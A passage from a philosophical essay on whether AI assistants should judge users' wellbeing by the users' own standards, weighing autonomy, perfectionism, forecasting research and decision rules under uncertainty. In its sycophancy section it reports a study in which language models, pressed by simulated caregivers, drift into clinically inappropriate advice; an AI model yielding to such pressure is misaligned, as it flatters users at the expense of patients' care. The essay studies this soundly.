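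Leaving an assistant is also harder than it sounds. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, point out that when people rely on an AI system for something critical to their lives, that reliance makes them vulnerable to its faults. After a year, the assistant has Ines's budget, her drafts and a record of her decisions. She also can't decide to leave over its standard of benefit unless she knows what that standard is.

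The argument fits assistants better than governments in two respects. A ministry has to adopt one timetable for a school attended by the children of both hedonists and Aristotelians, whereas an assistant can use a different standard for each user. The assistant also works on the user's behalf, which gives it a reason to defer that doesn't depend on the limits of state power. An architect who thinks that open kitchens make families happier can tell a client so, but if she wants a separate kitchen and he draws an open one, he has failed at the job he agreed to do.

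The strength of the argument depends largely on whether the user knowingly chose the standard. A monastery might offer its novices an assistant that judges their week by how well they kept the rule of prayer. A novice who picks it for that reason has exercised her authority. The argument applies most strongly to general-purpose assistants, whose users haven't agreed to any particular view of the good life and may not realise that the assistant relies on one.

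### If the user is wrong about her good

Perfectionists think that some ways of living are better than others, regardless of what the people living them believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes accounts that relate the human good to the development of human nature, such as Thomas Hurka's, from accounts that don't refer to human nature. John Rawls, for example, characterised perfectionism as requiring the greatest achievement of human excellence in fields such as art and science.

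Most perfectionists would approve of Ines's ambitions. But suppose she tells the assistant that only pleasant months matter, and that she means to keep her job and never compose again. A perfectionist can say that she is wasting her life, and that an assistant that helps her do so isn't benefiting her. Arneson summarises the case for paternalism as the thought that if one can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. The perfectionist can extend this to helping people towards what is really good for them. Respecting Ines surely includes caring about how her life actually goes, and her own standard could be mistaken.

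Haybron and Tiberius can accept that she is mistaken. Their claim is about who may decide, and people can have the authority to make bad decisions. An election official who is certain that the voters chose the worse candidate must still declare that candidate the winner.

Perfectionists can respond by counting autonomy as one excellence among others. On this view, Ines loses something when an assistant steers her, but a small loss of autonomy could be worth a large gain in achievement. For Haybron and Tiberius, by contrast, autonomy determines who gets to weigh such gains and losses. It is hard to see what evidence could settle this disagreement, and intermediate positions are possible. Dworkin finds both kinds of reasoning in Mill. A utilitarian argument for liberty can establish only a presumption against interference. An argument from the absolute value of free choice is stronger, but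 Dworkin thinks even this argument allows some paternalism. Mill himself thought the law should not enforce a contract by which someone sold himself into slavery, since the seller would be using his freedom to give it up.

So respect for autonomy gives the assistant a strong reason to defer to Ines, though probably not an absolute one. Uncertainty about wellbeing strengthens the case for deferring, since a developer with a credence of 0.3 in perfectionism has less reason to push Ines back towards composing than a convinced perfectionist.

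### Whether deference is neutral

Pragmatic subjectivism favours conceptions of the good that concern only the person who holds them, although it can look as if it treats all conceptions equally. Haybron and Tiberius discuss a man called Fred, who wants to live under a shared religion. If the government promotes each citizen's wellbeing by that citizen's own standard, Fred's neighbours will go on worshipping in different ways or not at all, so he won't get the life he thinks is best for him.

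One can reply that no policy is neutral in its effects, and that pragmatic subjectivism only has to avoid ranking conceptions of the good by how correct they are. Officials disregard Fred's good because his conception of it requires other people to live in a certain way, and his authority over his own affairs doesn't extend to theirs. They don't do so because they consider religion worthless. This reply is reasonable, but it means that pragmatic subjectivism is neutral only about wellbeing, not about morality. It relies on a moral premise about where each person's authority ends, which Fred may reject on religious grounds.

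An assistant can do more for Fred than a government can. It can help him find a town with a strong congregation or plan the move there. It can't use his neighbours' assistants to convert them, since that would be applying his standard to their lives.

The way an assistant asks for a user's view can introduce a less obvious bias. If a woman thinks that her good is inseparable from her family's, the question "What would make *your* life go well?" prompts her to think of it separately. Laukkonen and colleagues note that ideas such as autonomy, happiness and family obligation mean very different things in different societies. If she says that a good life for her is one in which her parents are content with her, the assistant can defer to that answer, but it would fail her if it treated the answer as an evasion and kept asking what she really wanted.

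### Whether candid advice is enough

Someone could accept that Ines has authority over her life and still deny that an assistant must adopt her standard. An old friend who tells her that she should spend these years near her parents while they are healthy speaks from his own view of a good life, but leaves the decision to her. Arguing with her about what matters can be a way to treat her as an equal, and a friend who never did so might seem to be humouring her. Perhaps the assistant could likewise judge her options by the objective list, tell her it is doing so, and let her decide.

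This objection succeeds against any form of deference that forbids the assistant to express a view, but it doesn't show that the assistant may build that view into the rest of its help. Ines can discount an opinion when she knows it is one, but not when it only affects which plan the assistant lists first or whether a budget assumes she will move home. Most of an assistant's work consists of small decisions like these, which nobody announces as advice.

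Even open advice can weaken Ines's authority if it is constant or sounds more certain than it should. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system that always appears certain becomes an authority, and say that one that shows uncertainty preserves people's moral responsibility. The assistant could therefore tell Ines once that philosophers disagree about how much achievement matters, and that on some views two years near her family would be better for her. If she still wants to write the opera, the assistant should plan for the opera and not raise the subject again every time she has a bad week.

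### Where developers and researchers stand

In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Anthropic regards paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally err on the side of their autonomy.

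OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. The 2025 versions told the assistant to briefly point out when a conversation seemed to conflict with the user's broader, long-term goals, and to respect the user's decision once the user understood the concern.

Neither set of rules amounts to deference as Haybron and Tiberius understand it. The Model Spec's appeal to the user's goals comes close, but people have goals, such as supporting an unemployed brother, that they don't see as part of their own good. Anthropic's appeal to flourishing leaves the standard more open. Anthropic also says that acceptable forms of reliance on Claude are those a person would endorse on reflection, which resembles the test of moderately informed and reflective consent. But a model that follows this guidance still has to decide whether Ines, alone with her score in the second winter, is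 flourishing.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose going further in *Position*. They argue that training models on people's immediate approval produces assistants that tell users what they want to hear. They want providers to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any pushback by citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could always overrule it.

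Choosing a coach means consenting to criticism, so this proposal avoids much of what makes paternalism objectionable. But that consent doesn't guarantee that the coach uses the user's standard. Some of the measures of success that Anderson and colleagues suggest, such as reduced regret and progress towards goals, depend largely on what the user cares about. They also suggest the PERMA Profiler, a questionnaire named for positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. A coach trained to raise people's scores on it would push a contented hermit towards company. He could overrule each suggestion, but the suggestions would still be based on an objective list that he hadn't agreed to. Anderson and colleagues concede that an opt-in design doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and framing can still steer people, and they want audits of those choices.

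Laukkonen and colleagues ask who should set the goals. They contrast consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help align their immediate actions with their higher-order goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. Their model, which they call scaffolded autonomy, is a client's relationship with a doctor or lawyer, who knows more and guides the client but leaves the client the final choice. Guidance of this kind would protect Ines's composing hours from her February moods. But they leave open what a system should do when its assessment of someone's long-term flourishing starkly contradicts what that person says they want, which is the case that deference is supposed to settle.

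The comparison with lawyers and doctors also has a legal version. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational agents that present themselves as advisers should have a fiduciary duty to act in the best interests of the people who rely on them. In practice, the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the agents. A fiduciary must not profit at the client's expense and must disclose conflicts of interest. If payday lenders funded a platform, its assistant would have to say so when a user asked about small-business loans.

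This tells the assistant whose interests to serve, but not what those interests are. Erickson's examples of fiduciaries include lawyers, who largely take the client's aims as given, and parents, who often have to decide what is good for a child. Anderson and colleagues likewise use a parent who refuses a child's requests for candy as a model of trustworthy help. Neither comparison with parents suits a competent adult. Erickson is closer to the lawyer's approach when he responds to the worry that an overprotective fiduciary might refuse to recommend a vape. He thinks an agent could provide the information with a warning about the risks, as an adviser and not a moral authority. He would still have it refuse some egregious requests, and says that where to draw the line depends on factors such as how severe and likely the harm is and whether it falls on anyone else.

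London and Heidari give the most precise account of when help respects a person's own conception of the good. They represent each life plan open to someone as a point *b* in a set *Q*, and use a function *v* to rate it separately on each of the person's considered life goals. They don't add the ratings up, because some people deny that a single scale can measure everything they value. One plan is better than another, written *v*(*b*′) ≻ *v*(*b*), only if it rates at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. The maximal plans, *M*(*Q*, *v*), are those in *Q* that no other plan in *Q* beats. An interaction that changes *Q* to *Q*′ is permissible only if, for every plan *b* in *M*(*Q*, *v*), some plan *b*′ in *Q*′ rates at least as high as *b* on every goal.

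Suppose that Ines also cares about closeness and comfort. Out of ten, she rates the job 2 for achievement, 4 for closeness and 8 for comfort, the opera 9, 3 and 2, and moving home 4, 9 and 6. No option beats another on every goal, so all three are maximal. The assistant may drop a plan to keep the job and also work weekends if she rates it 2, 2 and 5. But London and Heidari count information as a resource, so if the assistant hid the part-time teaching post because it had heard how much she values achievement, it could take away a plan she has reason to consider. She is entitled to make the trade-off herself, even if she is likely to choose the opera.

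Their account combines deference with a requirement that people keep real access to a minimum level of certain basic capabilities, such as health, whatever their life goals are. People may still choose to live below that minimum if they are free to do otherwise. Ines could keep her job, so her poverty reflects her own view of a good life. It would be an injustice if she had no alternative.

London and Heidari define unjustified paternalism by contrast with the rare cases in which paternalism is justified. In an example they adapt from Alan Goldman, a woman distracted by talking with a friend on a subway platform steps onto a downtown train although she wants to go uptown, and the friend pulls her off. He is justified because he knows what she would choose by her own considered values, she lacks a fact that would change her choice, he has no time to tell her, and pulling her off burdens her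 less than taking the wrong train would. Paternalism is unjustified if the helper misjudges the person's values, the person is already acting on informed and considered values, the helper could have told them the missing fact, or the burdens of intervening outweigh the risks of not intervening. Their example is someone who buys a monitoring system for an older relative because he ranks her safety above her privacy, when she ranks her privacy higher.

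On this definition, an assistant in conversation with its user is hardly ever justified in acting paternalistically, because it can nearly always tell the user what it knows. The exceptions are mostly cases when the assistant acts while the user is away, or when the user has arranged the interference in advance. London and Heidari describe software that people install before a night of drinking to stop themselves from sending messages they would regret. Ines could similarly ask the assistant one afternoon to block her rival's reviews after midnight. If she wants to see them at two in the morning, the assistant will be frustrating that desire on her own instructions.

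## The argument that users know best what is good for them

Respect for autonomy would give an assistant a reason to defer to Ines even if she were a poor judge of her own good. Another argument for deference is that she is the best available judge of her own good. John Stuart Mill gave the classic version in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that even the most ordinary people have far better means of knowing their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. He concluded that when society interferes in someone's private life, it will probably do so wrongly and in the wrong place.

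Haybron and Tiberius extend this reasoning from people's feelings to their views of wellbeing. As Hersch describes their argument in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, nobody has direct access to what is good for people, and even experts could easily be wrong about the nature of wellbeing. But in practice the major theories agree about what matters most for most people, such as health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering, and most people value these things too. They conclude that people's welfare values are unlikely to be radically mistaken, and that collecting them is the best way to find out what is good for people.

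An assistant could reason the same way about a single user, but Mill's premise doesn't cover all of Ines's view of her good. She knows how last winter felt and how badly she composes without sleep. Knowing her own feelings doesn't settle whether she is right about achievement, since philosophers know their own feelings just as well and still disagree about wellbeing.

### Hersch's objections

Hersch considers pragmatic subjectivism the most promising attempt to guide policy without a theory of wellbeing, but thinks it fails. One of his objections is that nobody can tell welfare values from a person's other values without such a theory. Suppose a nurse tells a ministry that she values honesty, her garden, her pension and her patients' recovery. To promote her good by her own standard, the ministry has to know which of these values bear on it. Haybron and Tiberius leave this practical question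 for another occasion, since they expect most policies to concern values that are easy to classify, such as health. Hersch replies that we can't judge whether welfare values are good evidence of wellbeing until we know which values they are.

Hersch considers whether they could borrow a method from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Hausman treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them when they have true beliefs about their options, judge their own good competently and are trying to benefit themselves. He relies on platitudes about wellbeing, rather than a theory, to recognise such cases. But Hersch points out that platitudes can equally support other measures, such as people's reports of how happy they are. When two measures favour different policies, the platitudes don't determine which to follow.

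Hersch also objects that nobody can say people's values are mostly right without a standard to judge them by. If a man values avoiding doctors and refuses treatment, an objective list theorist will say that he may be mistaken about his good. Anyone who insists that welfare values are always reliable rules this out, and so assumes substantive subjectivism without admitting it. If the claim is only that they are usually reliable, we need a way to tell when they fail. A theory of wellbeing would provide one, but pragmatic subjectivism is supposed to do without a theory, and Hersch finds nothing else in Haybron and Tiberius's account that could provide it.

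These objections lead to a dilemma. If all the major theories agree, deference is redundant, because a ministry could follow any of them and reach the same verdict. If they disagree, deference would be useful but loses its support, because the theories' agreement was the reason for thinking people were right. Hersch concludes that the epistemology of wellbeing "has no favorites". He then proposes an intermediate account that takes one core requirement from each theory, but this combines the theories without defending the claim that users know what is good for them.

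### How a defender could reply

An assistant can answer the objection about classification better than a ministry can, because it can ask the user. Whether honesty is among the nurse's welfare values depends, by definition, on how she sees it. To answer, she needs the concept of a life going well for her but not a theory of it, much as a patient can tell a doctor which injury hurts more without a theory of pain. The objection is stronger against software that infers values from screenshots, and when people have never separated their welfare values from their other values.

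The charge of redundancy is also too strong. Every major theory may imply that friendship is good for Ines, but an assistant planning her week cannot work out from any of them who her friends are or whether she would rather see them one at a time. It needs these details, and she is the obvious person to ask.

Still, theories of wellbeing disagree about more of what an assistant does than of what a government does. Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, argues that many of their disagreements don't matter to policy, because governments deal with whole populations and have to stay out of much of private life. He imagines someone who wants to buy her spouse a birthday present but finds the search for the perfect gift very stressful. Buying the present benefits her on a desire theory, but may harm her on a theory on which only her state of mind matters. A government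 doesn't need to decide whether the purchase is good for her, but an assistant might face that question if she asks for help and then complains that the search is ruining her week.

The demand for a yardstick is harder to meet. A defender could test people's judgement on questions where the theories of wellbeing agree, but this wouldn't show whether to trust it where they disagree. People would do well on the test, since most value health and dislike suffering. Convinced hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists would do equally well, so a good result wouldn't show which of them to believe about Ines's opera.

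One could reply more modestly that the evidence doesn't favour any view of wellbeing, whether Ines's or the developer's, and that respect for her could break the tie. This position is reasonable, but it rests mainly on respect. The argument from knowledge contributes little, because a tie in the evidence is also compatible with hedging among the theories.

### Two users who cannot both be right

Even if a user's opinion is good evidence of what is good for them, that might not entitle them to deference. Suppose one of an assistant's users, Hal, is a hedonist and another, Ana, is an Aristotelian. If a single theory of wellbeing is true of everyone, at least one of them is wrong.

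Suppose also that these are the only two theories, that the assistant starts with a credence of 0.5 in each, and that it thinks any given person has a 60 per cent chance of believing the true one. After hearing from Hal, it should raise its credence in hedonism to 0.6. After hearing from Ana too, it should lower it back to 0.5, because her opinion cancels his. The evidence never supports using hedonism for Hal and Aristotelianism for Ana.

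More users make the problem worse. On these assumptions, each hedonist multiplies the odds in favour of hedonism by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each Aristotelian divides them by 1.5. If 60 of 100 users are hedonists and all of them formed their views independently, the odds on hedonism are 1.5 to the power of 20, or about 3,300 to 1. The assistant should then plan for pleasure on behalf of everyone, including the 40 Aristotelians, which is the opposite of deference. People influence one another's views, so the real odds would be far less extreme, but they would still favour applying the majority's view to the minority.

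Hal and Ana could both be right if what is good for people depends on their attitudes. But that view is substantive subjectivism, and an assistant that relied on it would no longer be following a rule that holds whatever wellbeing turns out to be.

The evidence can justify trusting each of them about narrower matters. If hedonism is true, Ana still knows better than the assistant whether she enjoys choir practice more than chess. If Ana's theory is true, Hal knows which skills he has the patience to develop. Each of them may also have authority over priorities, because a theory can count both friendship and achievement as good without fixing how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The argument from knowledge therefore gives the assistant a strong reason to consult Ines about her life, but a much weaker reason to adopt her standard of what makes it go well.

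### What most people think makes a life go well

If many people's opinions are evidence about wellbeing, it matters what those opinions are. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues tested all three families of theories on members of the public. In their first study, 1,253 people recruited online each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player. The researchers varied one of three things (how happy he was, how much he achieved or whether he had wanted that career) and held the other two fixed. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well his life went for him.

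| What the story varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three factors affected the ratings, so most people don't seem to hold any of the three theories in its pure form. Happiness mattered most overall, but mainly because participants gave such low ratings when Richard was sad. Raising any one factor from neutral to high increased the rating by 0.77 to 0.99 points.

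The second study, with 1,128 participants, compared happiness with getting what one wants and with achievement. In one story, Jenny always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris but teaches ballet in a small town, and is happy. In another, she has the life in Paris that she always wanted and would still choose, but is miserable. Happy people who lacked what they wanted scored 5.57 on average, compared with 3.71 for unhappy people who had it. Happy people who had achieved little scored 5.02, compared with 3.89 for unhappy people who had achieved a great deal.

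Bronsteen and colleagues admit that Jenny may be more unhappy in one story than she is unsuccessful in another, which would make the comparison unfair. They therefore rely more on a regression that uses participants' ratings of how happy, successful and satisfied each character was. In the stories that set happiness against getting what one wants, happiness had a standardised coefficient of 0.66, compared with 0.18 for success and 0.09 for getting what one wants. Some participants may also have taken the question "How well is Jenny's life going for her?" to be about happiness. Bronsteen and colleagues think this unlikely, but Ines might also take it that way if an assistant asked her the same question.

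These results support Haybron and Tiberius's claim that people value much the same things, but they don't help Ines. In the second winter she would be much like the miserable ballerina, living the life she chose but enjoying it very little. An assistant that treated public opinion as its best evidence would have a reason to steer her back to her job.

People don't always choose what they expect will make them happiest. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin and colleagues gave survey respondents pairs of hypothetical options and asked which they would choose and which would bring them greater subjective wellbeing, such as happiness or satisfaction. The answers usually matched, but there were systematic exceptions. Expected effects on people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status helped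 explain their choices even after accounting for predicted wellbeing. A hedonist can call the exceptions mistakes, while an objective list theorist can call some of them wise. The survey can't show which exceptions are mistakes, because that would require the standard that Hersch says is missing.

### How well people predict their own feelings

Mill's narrower claim is easier to test, since people can predict a feeling and later report whether they had it. Much of the early research counted against it. Psychologists found that people tend to overestimate how strongly or how long they will react to future events, an error known as the impact bias. But *When and Why People Misestimate Future Feelings* notes that more recent work finds that accuracy varies considerably, and that much of the older research concerned rare events such as elections.

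*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people predict their feelings on ordinary days. For a week, 209 people rated their feelings several times a day on scales from 0 to 100, and each evening predicted how they would feel the next day. Compared with their ratings in the moment, they overestimated their positive feelings by about 3 points and their negative feelings by about 6. In another study, each morning for two weeks, 69 people named the event they least looked forward to. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated how negative it would make them feel by 0.16 and underestimated how positive by 0.15.

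Moeck and colleagues conclude that people are reasonably accurate about their everyday feelings. This fairly describes the average errors, but people were worse at predicting how one day would differ from another. When they predicted that the next day would be 10 points more pleasant than usual for them, they rated it only about 2.6 points higher than usual. Longer forecasts were also less accurate, with predictions made before the study began overestimating negative feelings during the coming week by 16 points. Ines has to forecast two years of an unfamiliar life, so these results are only limited reassurance, although they raise the possibility that the poverty will feel less bad than she expects.

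The measured accuracy of a forecast also depends on what it is compared with. When Moeck and colleagues compared forecasts with people's evening recollections instead of their ratings in the moment, the next-day error for negative feelings disappeared. Hedonists care about feelings in the moment, while someone who thinks wellbeing consists in how people judge their lives may care more about the recollection. A test of whether people can predict their own good therefore has to assume something about what that good is.

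People are less reliable about their own conduct than about their feelings. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reviews research in which people underestimated how long their tasks would take and expected to carry out intentions that they later abandoned. Peers predicted someone's exam score or laboratory performance more accurately than the person did, because they gave more weight to past results and less to hopes. Outsiders can also be too optimistic, and the paper itself finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their goals. If Ines says she will finish the opera in two years, the assistant should ask how long her last three pieces took. It can doubt her timetable without doubting that finishing would be good for her.

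### Whether software predicts better than the person

If software could predict people's satisfaction better than they can, an assistant might have a reason to set aside what they say. The best recent comparison comes from Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, and concerns films. They describe a member's rating of a film as a sum,

*y* = *q* + *μ* + *τ* + *ε*,

where *q* is the film's general appeal, *μ* is how generously the member rates films, *τ* is the match between this member and this film, and *ε* is the noise of the occasion, such as the viewer's mood. A recommender system can estimate *q* and *μ* precisely from millions of past ratings, but it sees only the part of *τ* that the ratings have revealed. The member may also know that the trailer left her cold.

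In 2023 and 2024, the film website MovieLens asked its members to guess how they would rate films they said they hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues compared 551 of these guesses, from 277 members, with the ratings the members gave the same films at least a day later. The guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings. The correlation was 0.34 for the website's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for three stronger systems that Chen and colleagues built. Adding the guess to the data the software already used reduced the mean squared error of its predictions by 26 per cent.

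In some respects, the software did about as well as the members. When a member later rated two films differently, the member's guesses had ranked them correctly 72 per cent of the time and the stronger systems had done so 64 to 67 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the software did as well as the member or better. The sample is also selective, since members ignored 98.8 per cent of the prompts and the comparison covers only films they later rated.

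A film is much simpler than two years of someone's life, but a similar division of knowledge seems plausible. Many people have moved back near their parents and taken part-time work, so an assistant could learn a lot from their experience. Ines's knowledge of herself would count for more in the choice to give up a salary to write an opera, because far fewer people have done that.

Researchers have also tested whether language models can predict how satisfied people are with their lives. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, profiles of respondents to the World Values Survey and asked each model to answer the survey's life-satisfaction question as that person would. The models' answers largely preserved the links between wellbeing and social and economic position, but varied much less than people's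 actual answers. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that all four models it tested gave too little weight to how free people felt, and three gave too much to education. An assistant that relied on such predictions might therefore underestimate how much losing control of a decision would harm someone.

These tests count the respondent's own answer as correct, so no model could beat it. A fair test would ask both the person and the model in January to predict how satisfied the person will be in December, which neither study did. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) come somewhat closer. They showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life each would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. This supports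 treating the model as a better guide to Ines than a stranger would be, but not as a better guide than Ines herself.

### Deference and sycophancy

Deferring to a user's own view of what is good for them can require the opposite of sycophancy, the researchers' term for telling users what they want to hear, though the two may sound alike. Suppose Ines sends the assistant the first act of her opera and hopes to hear that it is finished. A sycophantic assistant praises it, but one that defers to her has to tell her that the last scene drags, because she values a good opera more than a pleasant evening.

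In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond when users want a clinically inferior option. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines and similar references, divided equally among older adults, children and animals. One model played the doctor or vet, and another played a caregiver, such as a parent or pet owner, for up to five turns. The caregiver either asked a neutral question or requested an inferior option. In some versions the caregiver also had one of five personas, one of which appealed to beliefs about responsible care. The patient's condition stayed the same throughout.

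The main measure was how often a model that first answered the neutral question appropriately gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this happened in 3.9 per cent of neutral conversations and 33.9 per cent of those in which the caregiver wanted the inferior option. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 19.3 and 70.2 per cent. Personas without a request for the inferior option added only 2.0 to 6.9 percentage points across the six models in the main comparison. The main results average the five personas, so they don't isolate the effect of appealing to values. When a persona accompanied the request, practical constraints produced the highest rate for every model.

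These figures probably overstate the effect, because another language model judged the advice. Two medical trainees reviewed some of the conversations and found that the request raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, compared with 46.7 according to the automatic judge. The caregivers were also simulated and kept pressing for the inferior option, so the study doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice.

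The timing suggests that the models were mostly giving in to pressure. All but the weakest of the six gave inappropriate advice in only 2.3 to 8.1 per cent of first replies to an inferior request, and the largest increase came one turn later. A model that judged benefit by the caregiver's wishes could have given that advice in its first reply, since neither those wishes nor the patient's condition had changed by the second turn.

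### When the user is deciding for someone else

Both arguments for deference weaken when a user asks about another person's life. Suppose Ines's mother breaks a hip, and Ines tells the assistant that rest would be kinder than the exercises the hospital recommends. Ines doesn't have the authority over her mother's affairs that she has over her own, and she has no special access to her mother's feelings. She may still know her mother's values well, so the assistant should ask her what her mother wants. Mishra and colleagues cite guidance from the American Medical Association that likewise emphasises the patient's known wishes or best interests, rather than just the preferences of the person deciding for them.

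Current models largely ignore this distinction. In 112 of the cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues compared requests for the inferior option from the patient with requests from the patient's adult child. The request raised the rate of inappropriate advice by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 when it came from the child, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When caregivers wanted the inferior option, the models asked about the patient's own preferences, or recommended checking them, in only 12.6 per cent of the replies in which they first gave inappropriate advice. In the cases about children, an instruction to prioritise appropriate care for the patient reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7 to 42.1 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1 to 32.4 per cent.

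The same advice can be acceptable in one of these conversations and a failure in the other. If Ines's mother understands that skipping the exercises will probably leave her unable to manage the stairs, and would still rather spend her remaining strength on her garden, an assistant that helps her plan life on the ground floor is deferring to her. That plan could still count as inappropriate care under the study's measure, which is based on clinical evidence and the patient's circumstances. If Ines makes the same request because she can't bear to watch her mother struggle, the assistant has learned about Ines's distress but doesn't yet know what would be good for her mother.

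## Decision rules that combine a user's view with uncertainty about wellbeing

When Ines asks about her own life, the assistant can base its answer on its credences in the theories of wellbeing and her view of her own good. Several rules can turn these into a plan, but they lead to different conclusions about what she should do.

The table scores each option from 0 to 10 for how good it would be for Ines. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured these things. The last row gives Ines's own overall scores, which are close to her ratings for achievement because she cares about achievement most.

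| Standard | Credence | Job | Opera | Move home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.4 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Desire theory | 0.3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Objective list | 0.3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Ines's own conception | none needed | 3 | 9 | 4 |

Full deference uses only the last row and picks the opera. The other rules use the credences.

### Following the likeliest theory

The simplest rule is to follow the most likely theory. Here that is hedonism, so the assistant would help Ines keep her job, even though both other theories rank the job last and the assistant has a credence of 0.6 that hedonism is false.

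The rule's verdict also depends on how one counts theories. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, object that learning of a subtle distinction within a theory can reverse the verdict. Suppose the assistant learns that there are two versions of hedonism, which measure the intensity of pain slightly differently, and gives each a credence of 0.2. Desire theory and the objective list are now the most likely theories, so the rule no longer selects the job. But the assistant is as confident as before that only pleasure and pain matter, and both versions of hedonism still favour the job.

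The assistant can avoid this problem by recommending the option most likely to be best, which is still the job, with a probability of 0.4. But suppose the opera becomes impossible, leaving Ines with the job and the move home. Desire theory and the objective list both rank the move home above the job, so the move home now has a 0.6 chance of being the better option. The assistant would switch its recommendation from the job to the move home because Ines lost an option it wasn't recommending. MacAskill and Ord describe a worse case, in which someone following this rule swaps A for B, B for C, and C for an option that is certainly worse than A.

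### Maximising expected value

Neither of these rules considers how much better one option is than another. To calculate an option's expected value, we multiply its score on each theory by the credence in that theory and add up the results. For the move home, this is

0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.3.

The job gets 5.6 and the opera 5.4, so the assistant should help Ines move home. The objective list ranks moving home first, and the other two theories rank it second.

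MacAskill and Ord defend a general version of this rule, which they call maximising expected choice-worthiness. An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, including moral reasons. They apply the rule only when each theory assigns amounts of choice-worthiness that can be compared with those of other theories.

Part of their argument is that a choice can be good even if no theory ranks it first. They imagine a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or not at all. If she gives the whole vial to either patient, she risks doing something extremely wrong. If she splits it, both patients survive, and on either view this is only slightly worse than the best option. Splitting the drug seems right, although she is certain that some other option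 is better.

MacAskill and Ord also argue that we should treat uncertainty about values in the same way as uncertainty about facts. It makes sense to assign a probability to a theory of value even though the theory is necessarily true or necessarily false, just as it does for the claim that the thousandth digit of pi is a 7. Someone who hasn't worked out the digit should still be willing to pay a dollar for a bet that returns ten dollars if it is a 7. People also can't always tell which kind of uncertainty they have. A friend of Ines's might doubt that moving home would do her much good without knowing whether he doubts that she would grow closer to her family or that closeness is good in itself. It would be strange if he had to settle that before advising her.

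Two of MacAskill and Ord's cases concern wellbeing directly. Charlie is fairly confident of hedonism but gives some credence to an objective list theory. He could plug into an experience machine that would make his life slightly more pleasant but deprive him of real friendship and achievement. MacAskill and Ord think it clear that he shouldn't take the risk, even if hedonism is true. Rebecca is equally unsure whether a good life is one of pleasure or of self-realisation. She can choose a life of pure pleasure, a life of study and seclusion, or a middle path that gives up one cocktail and one morning of contemplation but keeps almost all the benefits of both. She should clearly take the middle path.

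Ines's choice is less clear because her middle path, moving home, gives up more. It is 2 points worse than the best option if hedonism is true and 3 points worse if desire theory is. One can agree about Rebecca and still doubt that Ines should give up so much as insurance.

The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that people need to hedge about their own good. His example is Bob, who could visit an art gallery without giving anything up but knows he won't enjoy the art. Bob thinks it unlikely but possible that appreciating beauty is good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by walking home instead. MacAskill and Ord reply that Bob would give something up by visiting, since he could spend the time on something he enjoys. If he instead had two equally long routes home, one of them past great architecture, they think he should take that one. This seems right, but it supports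 hedging only when a person gives up nothing by doing so.

Riedener (2015) gives a more formal argument in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, showing that the expected-value rule follows from the standard axioms for rational choice under risk and a Pareto condition. This condition requires roughly that an option is better if it is better according to some theory and worse according to none. His subject is moral value, but one of his examples is uncertainty about what is good for a being. The proof assumes that one can compare all the theories precisely, which Riedener thinks may be false of some plausible ones.

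### Choosing for someone else

Charlie and Rebecca choose for themselves, using their own credences. If the assistant applies the rule to Ines, the credences come from the assistant or its developer, and she may never have considered hedonism.

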